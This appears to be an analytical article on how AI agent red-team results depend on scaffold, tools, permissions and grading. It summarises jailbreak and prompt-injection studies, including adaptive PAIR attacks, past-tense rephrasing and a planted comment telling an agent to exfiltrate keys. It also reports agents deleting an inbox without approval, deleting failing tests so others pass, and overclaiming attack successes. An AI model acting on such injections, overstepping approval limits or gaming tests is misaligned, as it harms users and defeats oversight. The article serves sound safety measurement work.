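# How agent red-team findings depend on scaffold, tools and permissions

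## The parts of an AI agent and what a red-team result measures

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as reading files, running commands, browsing the web and sending messages. The software turns some of the model's text into actions, returns the outcome to the model and calls it again, sometimes dozens of times for one request. Without this software and its tools, the model only produces text, and testers call it a bare model. Red teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to learn what harm it can do. Red teaming an agent tests the model together with everything attached to it, so changing the attachments can change the finding even when the model stays the same.

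This software has no settled name. Anthropic calls it a harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for the part that runs the agent and "scaffolding" for the instructions, tools and format the model works from. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven agents, treats the two words as near-synonyms. Below, "scaffold" means all the software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls, manages its context and decides when it stops. An evaluation harness is a separate program that runs a finished agent through test tasks and records the scores.

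Scaffolds vary widely in size and safety controls. The smallest that Barbaste and colleagues examined, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python. Its only tool is a command shell, and its only safety controls are limits on cost and steps. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has 43 tools. OpenAI's Codex has written policy rules, a second model that reviews approvals, and an operating-system-level sandbox.

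### One run, from prompt to stop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the loop inside Claude Code in enough detail to follow a single run. Its example begins with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" (a file of login code) and ends four turns later with the tests passing.

The scaffold puts a good deal of text before that request, including the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every call) and the definitions of the available tools. Claude Code also adds CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions, and notes that Claude saved in earlier sessions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes load at the start. Memory, in the strict sense, refers to these notes, which carry information from one session to the next. A tester could rewrite the system prompt, empty the project file or wipe the memory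 without changing the user's request.

The model then produces its first output. This output depends on the model version and the sampling settings: the temperature and decoding scheme used to pick each next piece of text, the limit on output length, and the amount of reasoning the model does first. Claude Code exposes the amount of reasoning as an "effort" option with levels from low to max, and uses the model's default if nobody sets it.

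In the documented run, the model's first output is a tool call requesting Bash, the command shell, to run the project's tests with `npm test`. The model can use Bash only because it is in the toolset, the list of tools that the scaffold provides. Users can add tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting outside services. Without Bash, the model could still have edited the login code, but it could not have run the tests or done anything else for which an attacker would need a shell.

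The permission check takes place between the request and its execution. Anthropic gives the order as deny rules, which block a tool in every mode, then the permission mode, then allow rules, and finally a callback that passes the decision to a person or a program. The permission mode is the product setting that determines which actions run immediately, which go to an automatic check and which wait for a person. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes. With no extra rules in place, the test command and the later edit to auth.ts are handled as follows.

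| Permission mode | Running `npm test` | Editing auth.ts |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Waits for a person | Waits for a person |
| Accept edits | Waits for a person | Runs |
| Plan | Goes to an automatic check, or waits for a person where that check is unavailable | Waits until a person approves the plan |
| Auto | Runs unless background checks block it | Runs unless background checks block it |
| Don't ask | Fails without prior approval | Fails without prior approval |
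| Bypass permissions | Runs | Runs |

The mode a session starts in depends on how someone launches it. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Scripted runs start in Manual, and if nobody has arranged for approvals, Claude Code denies every call that needs one. Red teams tend to script their runs, so a team that leaves the mode unset will test an agent whose commands mostly fail, even though they would mostly run for a person at a terminal. The scaffold's version also belongs in the record, because auto mode was only a research preview in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

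The run continues after a denial. The model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's output and typically tries another route or reports that it could not proceed.

Permission settings also change the text the model receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex writes its sandbox and approval rules into the prompt and appends a new message when either changes. Claude Code's auto mode encourages the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. So a tester who compares two permission modes is usually comparing two sets of instructions as well as two gates.

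If the command is allowed to run, any sandbox limits what it can reach, though the limit may cover less than a user expects. The Codex sandbox, for example, applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own restrictions. Sandboxes are safeguards, meaning checks or barriers outside the model. Other safeguards are the auto-mode classifier, filters on the provider's servers, and hooks, which are pieces of a developer's own code that can block a call before it runs. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, distinguishes instructions, which are advisory, from permissions, sandboxes and operating-system isolation, which are enforced. This distinction matters most for interpreting a failure. A line in CLAUDE.md that forbids pushing code works only if the model complies, but a deny rule on the same command works whatever the model outputs.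 An attack that gets past the deny rule has therefore exploited a flaw in the scaffold or in the rule.

The test results show three failures, and the model reads auth.ts and its test file. The full contents of both files enter the model's input, including anything a stranger may have written in them. The scaffold determines how this material is presented, and a different scaffold could label it as untrusted or filter it.

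Each result joins the context, the running record that the model receives on every call. When the context nears the model's limit, Claude Code compacts it by replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, but project instructions survive because Claude Code sends CLAUDE.md again with every request. In a long session, an instruction such as "leave the production database alone" therefore gives stronger protection in CLAUDE.md than in the user's first message.

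The model then edits the code and reruns the tests. They pass, and the model answers in plain text with no tool call, which ends the loop. The loop could also have ended because the run reached a cap on turns or spending, an error occurred, or the model refused. A cap of two tool-using turns would have stopped this run before the edit. In a red-team log, a run stopped by the cap and a refusal both appear as "no harm done", but only the refusal is evidence about the model's behavior.

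### Three kinds of finding

The same run can go wrong with or without an outside attacker. If the user asks for a hidden master password in the login code, that is direct misuse, a harmful request that the agent's own user makes openly. In another case, the user is honest, but an outside contributor has left a comment in the test file telling the agent to send the project's secret keys to a web address. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, which means redirecting an agent by planting instructions in material it reads.

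An agent can also misbehave when nobody attacks it, for example by deleting failing tests so that the remaining ones pass. Propensity is how often an agent does something harmful or unauthorised without anyone attacking it or asking it to. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which a security researcher reported that her agent began deleting her inbox although she had told it to wait for approval. They also point to separate benchmarks for separate problems, including AgentHarm for harmful multi-step tasks and AgentMisalignment for propensity.

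The distinction matters because a setting can change one kind of finding without affecting another. For example, requiring human approval can stop a planted instruction, because the person asked to approve is the intended victim and has every reason to refuse an odd command if she notices it. It doesn't stop direct misuse, because the attacker is the one approving the command.

The auto-mode classifier has a similar gap. Anthropic describes it as blocking actions that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or appear to come from hostile content the agent has read. The first and third categories correspond fairly directly to propensity and injection. A backdoor that the user openly ordered does not go beyond the request, so on this description the main defences against it would have to be the model's own refusal and any filters the provider runs. Removing the web tools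 closes one channel for planted instructions but does not stop a user from typing the harmful request directly.

A single "safety" score for an agent therefore averages quantities that can change independently, so a new configuration may improve the score while making one of those quantities worse.

### Attack success rate as a function of the configuration

Red teams usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. A report needs to state what it counts as one attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates mostly count goals, even though the name suggests attempts. For example, a tester might try fifty times to make an agent leak one key and record a single success if any try works. This score is written as pass@k, meaning at least one success in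 k attempts, and it can rise steeply with k even though the agent hasn't changed.

Chouldechova and colleagues write a system's response as L(P; φ), where P is the prompt and φ is the configuration, which includes settings such as the system prompt, temperature, decoding scheme and length limit. A judge then marks the response as a success or a failure. An agent's configuration has more parts than a chatbot's, and Bisconti and colleagues describe an agent as S = (M, H, E), a model, a harness and an environment. At each turn, the harness builds an observation from the state of the environment, and the model returns text and sometimes a request for action. The harness checks the request and executes it if the rules permit, and the environment then moves to a new state. The same model could damage files with write access but not without it.

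Put together, these give a fuller account of what a red team measures:

ASR = R(model, scaffold, tools, prompt, memory, permissions, sampling, attacker, grader)

The first seven arguments make up the configuration, with safeguards counted under permissions. "Attacker" covers the goals, methods, number of tries and attack environment. A phrase such as "the model's ASR" specifies only one of the nine arguments. It is usable only when the other eight are known, and two models' rates are comparable only if those eight match or their differences have been shown not to matter.

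The grader looks like the most innocent item on the list, but it can create a difference between systems by itself. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the grader catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Then Chouldechova and colleagues show that

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on each. On the first system, the grader catches 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, so the expected measured rate is 60%. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%, and the expected measured rate is 46%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the grader. The same kind of error could easily create a gap between two scaffolds, because their transcripts look different even when the agents do the same things. Graders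 that inspect the final state of the files should be less affected than graders that read transcripts.

A low attack success rate (ASR) can mean either that the agent declined to carry out the attack or that it was unable to. Bisconti and colleagues separate a safety failure, in which the agent can operate its environment and uses that ability to do harm, from a capability failure, in which it calls the wrong tool or writes invalid output and achieves nothing. An ASR is hard to interpret without the agent's success rate on harmless tasks in the same configuration, which helps distinguish inability from refusal.

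### A question about a model or a question about a product

*HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark for agent scaffolds, calls safety "a joint property of the model and the harness". People still want to know about each part, and they ask red teams two questions. The first is how a model behaves across the scaffolds it may run in, and the second is how a product behaves as people actually use it.

*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes two test settings. In the shared setting, seven models run inside one scaffold, OpenClaw, so differences between scaffolds cannot explain differences in the results. In the provider-native setting, models run in the scaffolds their makers supply, with two Claude models in Claude Code and an OpenAI model in Codex. The shared setting compares models only inside OpenClaw, and their ranking may change in another scaffold if scaffolds affect some models more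 than others. Separating the model's effect from the scaffold's requires running each of several models in several scaffolds and analyzing the results statistically.

*HarnessSafe* (2026) measures each combination of scaffold and model as a whole. One experiment keeps Claude Code as the scaffold and changes the model. Another compares seven combinations, including OpenCode with Qwen 3.7 Plus and Hermes Agent with Kimi K3. A difference in results between those two could come from the scaffold, the model or how the two interact. This hardly matters for choosing between the combinations, but it leaves unclear which part to fix.

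A test of a product also has to use the product's real settings. *HarnessSafe* runs every agent in the most permissive non-interactive profile that it natively supports. This is a sensible way to find out what an agent may do with few checks in its way, but a poor guide to how a default installation behaves. A company deciding whether its staff may use Claude Code needs results for the version, permission mode and tools that the staff will have. Those results are much less useful to a developer who plans to call the same model from her own scaffold, because she will replace most of the configuration that produced them.

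## Putting a chat model inside an agent scaffold

The most direct way to measure how a scaffold affects safety is to run the same test on a model with and without the scaffold, then compare the scores. Two studies from October 2026 did this with recent models. In one, a scaffold raised a model's compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 72%. In the other, two of three scaffolds made almost no difference on average. These results are easier to reconcile than they look. The idea that both studies test is older, and people still quote the original numbers.

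### The 2024 browser-agent result

The claim that a chatbot's refusals fail once the model becomes an agent dates largely from October 2024, when *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau et al., 2024) introduced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser. Many began as requests to a chatbot, and the researchers added an action such as emailing or posting the result.

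The conference version, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (2025), gives the best-known figures. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent, with no jailbreak (wording designed to defeat refusals) in either case. When people rewrote the requests to be more persuasive, the agent attempted 98%. Rates for the original requests varied widely between models, and agents running on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11% and 10%.

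The researchers also ran two partial tests of what caused the gap. In one, they gave the models dummy tools without the browser scaffold, and refusals stayed about as strong as in chat. In the other, they put a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat requests, which weakened refusals only for Gemini. Neither change alone explained the gap, and the researchers suggested that refusal training had not covered agent settings.

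All of these models are now at least two years old, so the jump from 12% to 74% is poor evidence about current agents. Some later work on coding agents found a smaller effect. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Saha and colleagues found that wrapping a model in a code agent multiplied the attack success rate by 1.6 on average.

Newer browser results often concern a different kind of attack. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites an Anthropic test in which planted instructions succeeded in 1.29% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, down from 49.36% against Sonnet 4.5. It also cites an ASR of 73.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on OS-BLIND, a benchmark in which the user's instruction is harmless and the danger lies in the computer environment. The user doesn't openly ask for harm in either test, so these results don't show whether the 2024 gap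 has closed.

### Five science agents and 50 chemistry requests

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested direct misuse with much newer models in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* They ran four GPT models on their own and inside five scaffolds for chemistry, drug discovery and biomedical research: CACTUS, ChemToolAgent, Biomni, STELLA and DrugAgent. Their 50 test requests were for chemical changes that would make a compound more harmful, for example more toxic or corrosive.

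Each system received every request in four forms. The first was the request as written. The second presented it through a scientific persona, and the third rephrased it in the past tense, a known way to weaken refusals. The fourth was PAIR, an adaptive attack that uses the target's previous answers to rewrite the request and try again.

For the first three forms, the researchers sampled three responses at temperature 0.6 and counted a success if at least one was harmful (pass@3). For PAIR, they ran one search per request and counted a success if any of its top three attempts worked. Three judges, all running on GPT-5.5, assessed the responses.

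The table gives the share of the 50 requests that succeeded, with direct prompting first and PAIR second.

| System | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 2% / 56% | 4% / 2% | 10% / 10% | 4% / 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% / 36% | 8% / 60% | 14% / 66% | 2% / 24% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% / 76% | 8% / 60% | 10% / 42% | 4% / 26% |
| Biomni | 24% / 76% | 14% / 56% | 8% / 50% | 4% / 28% |
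| STELLA | 2% / 62% | 4% / 54% | 8% / 50% | 2% / 30% |
| DrugAgent | 72% / 58% | 50% / 38% | 28% / 28% | 4% / 8% |

Under direct prompting, GPT-5.2's rate on the same requests rose from 2% to 20% in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent. CACTUS and STELLA changed no model's rate by more than 4 points, or two requests out of 50. DrugAgent's effect also shrank across the four models, from 70 points on GPT-5.2 to 46, 18 and then zero on GPT-6-Luna.

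A tester who used only direct requests would therefore have found nothing wrong with GPT-6-Luna in any of the five scaffolds. The adaptive attack, PAIR, succeeded on 2% of requests against bare GPT-6-Luna but on 8% to 30% once the model was in a scaffold. Its success rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60% against GPT-5.5, and from 10% to between 28% and 66% against GPT-5.6-Luna. Against GPT-5.2 it was already 56% without a scaffold, and CACTUS lowered it, although the same scaffold raised the rate against GPT-5.5 by 58 points. STELLA may be the most difficult scaffold for a tester to assess, because it looks harmless under direct prompting with every model but adds 52 points to PAIR's success rate against GPT-5.5.

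These PAIR increases probably overstate how much a scaffold helps a determined attacker, because PAIR did surprisingly badly against some of the bare models. Against bare GPT-5.5, it succeeded on 2% of requests, while putting the requests in the past tense succeeded on 26%. A real attacker would use whatever works. If each system is scored by its most successful condition out of the four, the success rate is 26% for bare GPT-5.5 and 52% to 60% for its scaffolded versions. The scaffolds then add 26 to 34 points, compared with 36 to 58 under PAIR alone. The increase becomes 0 to 30 points for GPT-5.6-Luna and 2 to 14 for GPT-6-Luna. The scaffolds still help the attacker in most pairings.

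ASR in the table can be low even when a model rarely refuses. Under direct prompting, GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of the time on average by itself and 8.7% of the time inside DrugAgent. Its ASR was low in both settings, so most of DrugAgent's responses were neither recognised refusals nor successful harmful answers. Some may have been incomplete or technically wrong. Lee and colleagues warn that technical errors are unlikely to remain a safeguard as models improve.

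General scientific competence doesn't explain the pattern either. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.2 scored 62% without a scaffold, 76% in STELLA and 28% in DrugAgent. Yet the model was far more compliant in DrugAgent, while its direct-request ASR did not rise in STELLA.

Tools do not appear to be the main cause of the higher attack success rate (ASR) in scaffolded models, though the evidence is limited. With GPT-5.5 under PAIR, turning off STELLA's external tools lowered the ASR from 54% to 52%, while turning off its memory raised it to 56%. Biomni's ASR rose from 56% to 60% without tools. With GPT-6-Luna, Biomni's ASR fell from 28% to 22% without tools, still far above the bare model's 2%.

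These were exploratory runs, not a proper ablation, which would remove one part at a time and leave the rest unchanged. STELLA, for instance, kept its code interpreter because it can't produce a final answer without it. The instructions, the added context, the repeated model calls and the way the scaffold coordinates them could each be responsible, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

The numbers have other limits:

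- All 50 requests concern harmful chemistry, and each one is worth 2 percentage points.
- GPT-5.5 was both a tested model and the judge of every response, and no chemist checked whether the harmful answers were correct.
- The researchers ran PAIR only once per system because of its cost, so nobody knows how much a second search would change the rates.
- The choice of pass@3 affects the size of the gaps. DrugAgent with GPT-5.2 scores 72% by that measure and 50.0% when averaged over the three runs.

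This could not plausibly erase a jump from 2% to 72%, but it could erase a difference of a few points. For example, with past-tense requests to GPT-5.6-Luna, STELLA raises the ASR by 4 points when measured by pass@3 but lowers it by 4 points when measured by the average.

### Three generic scaffolds and 60,112 answers

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is a much broader study with milder tests. It scored 60,112 responses from six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Gringras preregistered the study, recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, and logged the later changes to the plan.

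Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and a set of opinion questions for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench to check whether a model refuses harmful prompts without also refusing harmless ones.

Each model answered the questions without a scaffold and through three simple scaffolds. ReAct lets a model reason, call a tool and read the result, for up to five rounds. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, which the first copy may then revise. Map-reduce splits a question into sub-questions, sends each to a separate "worker" call, and has a final "reducer" call combine the answers.

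In results pooled across models and benchmarks, 75.9% of the bare models' responses were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for multi-agent and 68.6% for map-reduce. Before the study, Gringras had decided to count a scaffold as equivalent to the bare model if their safety rates were within 2 percentage points of each other. ReAct and multi-agent met this criterion. Map-reduce's rate was 7.3 points lower than the bare model's, or one additional unsafe response for every 14 questions.

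The ReAct scaffold had little opportunity to affect the results. Its only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt, and it called the model again only after a tool call. Of the 14,441 runs with the relevant records, 3,517 contained a tool call, so in about three-quarters the "agent" was a single model call with different instructions. A near-zero result for this scaffold is weak evidence about ReAct agents that search the web or edit files.

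The multi-agent average combines larger effects that partly cancel out. The critic raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 83.5% to 87.6%, but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions where the passage contains the answer.

A separate experiment, which kept the number of calls at four and changed only the review instructions, suggests that the wording of those instructions matters more than the number of calls. Neutral instructions moved each model's BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points from its direct score. Instructions to look aggressively for bias lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. The models answered "unknown" more often, even when the passage settled the question.

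Map-reduce lost points for a more mechanical reason. When it split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options. In the runs that Gringras traced, options appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step (some benchmarks have none), but in 0 of 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. The workers answered open-ended sub-questions, and the reducer, which received the original options, had to turn their answers into a choice.

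To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers without a scaffold, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored, recovering 91% of the loss. DeepSeek V3.2 recovered 66%, Mistral Large 2 63% and GPT-5.2 40%, but Llama 4 recovered nothing. Dropped options therefore explain much of the loss for most of these models. The exact shares are less certain because the new prompt also told workers to consider the options.

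A small test of LangChain, a widely used agent framework, supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek's score on 50 BBQ questions fell 28 points under Gringras's map-reduce, but only 4 under a LangChain version whose workers had access to the original question.

### Format and scoring

Because of the dropped options, Gringras tested how much the answer format matters by itself. Five models answered 220 matched questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Removing the options raised the share of safe answers from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. On MMLU, a general knowledge test included for comparison, correct answers fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. An earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported a BBQ gap of 16.2 points, more than three times the current figure of 4.8.

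The format gap doesn't directly estimate the map-reduce loss, because open-ended BBQ and TruthfulQA questions got higher safety scores, while map-reduce lowered the scores on both benchmarks. Map-reduce seems to lower scores by combining the formats, since workers answer without the options and the reducer then has to pick one. When every worker saw the full question, the multiple-choice totals were identical with and without the scaffold, at 772 of 1,100. Grading may also explain part of the format gap, since a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones.

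The grading method alone could reverse a conclusion. An earlier version of the study detected refusals with keywords, and Gringras later compared the results with those of a language-model judge. The keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. In one case, it showed DeepSeek's handling of borderline prompts changing by −14.2 points under a scaffold, while the judge showed a change of +3.6 points. Keyword matching tended to mistake an agent's long explanations for partial compliance. The chemistry study's refusal rates, though not its ASRs, also came from a keyword detector, which is a reason to be cautious about them.

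### Opposite effects on the same questions

Sycophancy is the clearest example of changes in individual models cancelling out in an average. Under map-reduce, the pooled share of answers that resisted the user's opinion barely moved, from 33.8% to 34.2%. On the same questions, Opus 4.6's share fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. A company relying on the pooled figure would expect little change, but its model's share could shift by more than 16 points in either direction.

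Gringras looked for a cause in the sub-questions that the model writes for its workers. Each test question describes a user with particular views, and the model sometimes copied those views into the sub-questions. Opus did this on 50.4% of questions and Llama 4 on 25.8%. Opus resisted the user's politics, values or opinions 18.7% of the time when it repeated them and 46.0% when it did not. For Llama 4 the figures were 12.4% and 35.8%. Map-reduce may help when it strips out the social pressure and hurt when it passes the pressure on. But the analysis was exploratory, and questions that invite a mention of the user's politics may be harder to resist anyway.

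Another weakness of the study is that Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Excluding Opus's results, the map-reduce loss is still 5.6 points, down from 7.3.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The choice of models can't account for the whole difference, because both studies tested GPT-5.2. DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's compliance with direct harmful requests by 70 points, while ReAct lowered the model's overall safety score by 0.8.

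Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the test prompts. The chemistry study consists entirely of harmful requests, some of them backed by an adaptive attacker. Most of Gringras's questions have no attacker, and only 125 of the 2,617 test items are prompts that a model should refuse. Scores on the other items could stay steady even if resistance to misuse collapsed. There is a hint of this in the XSTest and OR-Bench results, where map-reduce improved the overall score by 8.4 points but Llama 4's refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

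Averaging explains another part of the difference between the studies. The 70-point increase comes from one model in one scaffold. Across all 20 pairings in the chemistry study, the average increase under direct prompting is 9.5 points, or 3.5 without DrugAgent, and in half of the pairings the ASR did not rise. Individual pairs in Gringras's study can also show large changes, such as DeepSeek's loss of 37.8 points on TruthfulQA under map-reduce. Compared on equal terms, the direct-prompting results and the benchmark results look fairly similar, with many small changes and a few very large ones.

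The PAIR results do not shrink in the same way. Their average increase over the 20 pairings is 28.9 points, although the weak PAIR baselines inflate it. This increase is the best reason in the two studies to attack a scaffolded agent adaptively, even if its bare model has passed the same attack.

The scaffolds also differ. ReAct, the critic and map-reduce are generic routines, and Gringras deliberately left out features such as outside search. The science agents add specialist instructions, context and tools, any of which might make a harmful chemistry request look like ordinary work. Neither study ran PAIR against a plain ReAct agent with the same 50 requests, a test that would help show whether the specialist scaffold or the adaptive attack matters more.

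## Replacing one scaffold with another

Every agent needs a scaffold, so a red team often has to ask whether its findings would hold in a different one. Two scaffolds with the same tools can still differ in what text they show the model, how they help it after a mistake and when runs end. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents along 12 dimensions. In published tests, replacing one scaffold with another has changed a model's score by almost nothing in some cases and by as much as 80 percentage points in others. The largest changes mostly occur when one scaffold loses information or ends runs that the other would have continued.

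### How two scaffolds with the same tools differ

Scaffolds can place the same objective at different points in the prompt. In August 2026, Lasso Security, an AI security vendor, compared deepagents, an open-source scaffold, with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* (2026) describes the requests each built from the same system prompt. Deepagents added 7,041 characters of its own after that prompt, including planning guidelines and instructions for file tools and sub-agents. The Claude Agent SDK put only a 148-character identity line before it. Language models tend to use text at the end of a long input more reliably than text in the middle, so the same objective could have less influence on the model in deepagents.

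The Claude Agent SDK keeps most of its documentation in the tool definitions, which totaled 28,595 characters, including 9,114 for the planning tool. The complete requests were similar in length, about 37,000 characters for deepagents and 40,000 for the Claude Agent SDK, so comparing their sizes would not have revealed the difference.

Scaffolds also differ in the form a tool call takes. As *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) explains, mini-SWE-agent runs whatever shell command the model writes in its text, while OpenCode takes a structured call in JSON. A model that writes good commands but malformed JSON could work in mini-SWE-agent and fail in OpenCode.

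How a scaffold treats old tool results matters on long tasks. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested two versions of a coding scaffold called Yuj. The control kept the whole conversation and ended the run when the conversation no longer fitted in the context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. The other began shortening old results when the window was about half full. It kept the four newest results whole and only the beginning and end of older ones, with a tighter limit as they aged. In one run, a result of 26,684 characters shrank to 512. A rule like this could affect prompt injection, because an instruction planted in the middle of a long file would drop out of the model's view after several more tool calls, while one in the first line would stay.

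The second version of Yuj also detected stalls. If the model repeated a failing command and got the same error, the scaffold sent it a message to try something different. In a red-team test, that message might lead an agent to look for a way around a blocked action when it would otherwise have given up.

The model and the scaffold may also use different formats for tool calls. The Claude Agent SDK uses Anthropic's format, so other companies' models need a translation layer. When the translation fails, tools don't run and an attack can end after a single turn.

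### Lasso's test of attacking agents

Lasso tested two scaffolds on the attacking agent and left the targets unchanged. Its results therefore concern how well an automated red-teaming tool performs, and don't show which scaffold makes an agent easier to attack.

The attackers ran on five models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4. Lasso gave each model 20 missions against simulated applications in finance, law, healthcare, customer support and education. The attackers had to extract a system prompt, obtain sensitive information or get the application to produce harmful content. Lasso instructed them to use only one tool, which sent a message to the target. Every model attempted every mission five times in each scaffold, for 1,000 runs in all.

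The two scaffolds had similar overall success rates, about 21% and 19%. Underhill (2026) reports in *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* that Claude Sonnet 5 also did about equally well in both. But Kimi K2.6 succeeded in roughly 24% of its runs in deepagents and 1% in the Claude Agent SDK.

Kimi won 22 times in deepagents but only once in the Claude Agent SDK. The translation between formats interrupted its tool calls in the SDK, cutting its average attack from 14.3 turns to 1.0, so the drop in wins tells us little about its skill or willingness as an attacker. Without Kimi, the Claude Agent SDK would be slightly ahead across the other four models, so the near-equal averages depend partly on a compatibility fault.

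A content filter caused another difference. All the attackers reached their models through Microsoft's Azure service, with the same filter settings. Azure blocked about 20 of the attacks that GPT-5.4 sent through deepagents, on four missions that included extracting patients' social security numbers and getting advice on insider trading. On those missions, it blocked none of the attacks sent through the Claude Agent SDK, which formats its requests differently.

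DeepSeek-V4-Pro had similar totals in both scaffolds, but one scaffold was better for extracting system prompts and the other for producing harmful content. TechTalks links this difference to the position of the objective in the prompt. The test can't confirm this plausible explanation, because the tool descriptions and the added instructions changed at the same time.

Lasso also found that in 43 of the 100 combinations of model and mission, one scaffold succeeded at least once and the other never did. This sounds like strong evidence that the scaffold decides which attacks work, but chance could produce a similar number. Suppose every attempt has a 20% chance of success in either scaffold. The probability that all five attempts fail is then 0.8^5, or about 0.33, and the probability of at least one success is about 0.67. The probability that one scaffold succeeds and the other doesn't is

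2 × 0.33 × 0.67 ≈ 0.44

Chance alone would therefore give about 44 such combinations out of 100, even if the scaffolds were identical.

But real missions vary in difficulty, which lowers the number of flips expected by chance. If half the missions never succeeded and the other half succeeded 40% of the time, the average would still be 20%, but only about 7 combinations in 100 would flip. Kimi also accounts for some of the 43, perhaps 14 if its wins were spread evenly across the missions. The count is consistent with either a large scaffold effect beyond Kimi or almost none. To find out which, Lasso would have to run the same scaffold twice and count how many combinations flip between the two sets of runs.

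The attackers in the test scored their own attacks poorly. They claimed 303 successes, of which 155 were false, and missed 30 real ones. They overclaimed in both scaffolds, so changing scaffolds can't fix the problem for a team that lets its attacking agent grade itself.

### When a swap changes little

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models on ordinary programming tasks, rather than attacks, in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They also reran many of the model-scaffold combinations unchanged, a control that Lasso's count lacks. On the 45 hardest tasks, replacing the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%, while replacing the model changed 26%.

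Four of the models also ran on a larger set of about 445 tasks. In eight of the 12 comparisons between two scaffolds on one model, the 90% confidence interval ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were only 0.2 points apart, even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

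A single run could still have misled the researchers. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent fell behind OpenCode by a statistically significant 3.4 points. Over both runs, the gap between them was 1.8 points, which was not significant.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found small differences in success. They ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 tasks, and pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points. Token use per solved task differed by a factor of about 40 between Goose and OpenCode.

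That factor is probably too high. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's reported total averages only about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too low for a scaffold that resends its instructions and the conversation every time. Vats and Golev themselves say that differences in how scaffolds count tokens are likely part of the explanation. Liu and Han found a smaller range when they priced each run's tokens at the vendor's rates. The most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, and 3 to 4 times as much with another.

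Even the smaller range matters to a red team with a fixed budget. If one scaffold costs three times as much per attempt, the team can afford only a third as many attempts and will probably find fewer successful attacks.

Scaffolds with similar pass rates can also fail in different ways. Vats and Golev found that OpenHands-SDK accepted a wrong solution as finished in 14 of its 100 runs, while Goose and OpenCode never did. Two scaffolds in a red-team test could likewise have the same attack success rate, even if failed attacks in one come from the agent stopping early and those in the other from it carrying out the attack incorrectly.

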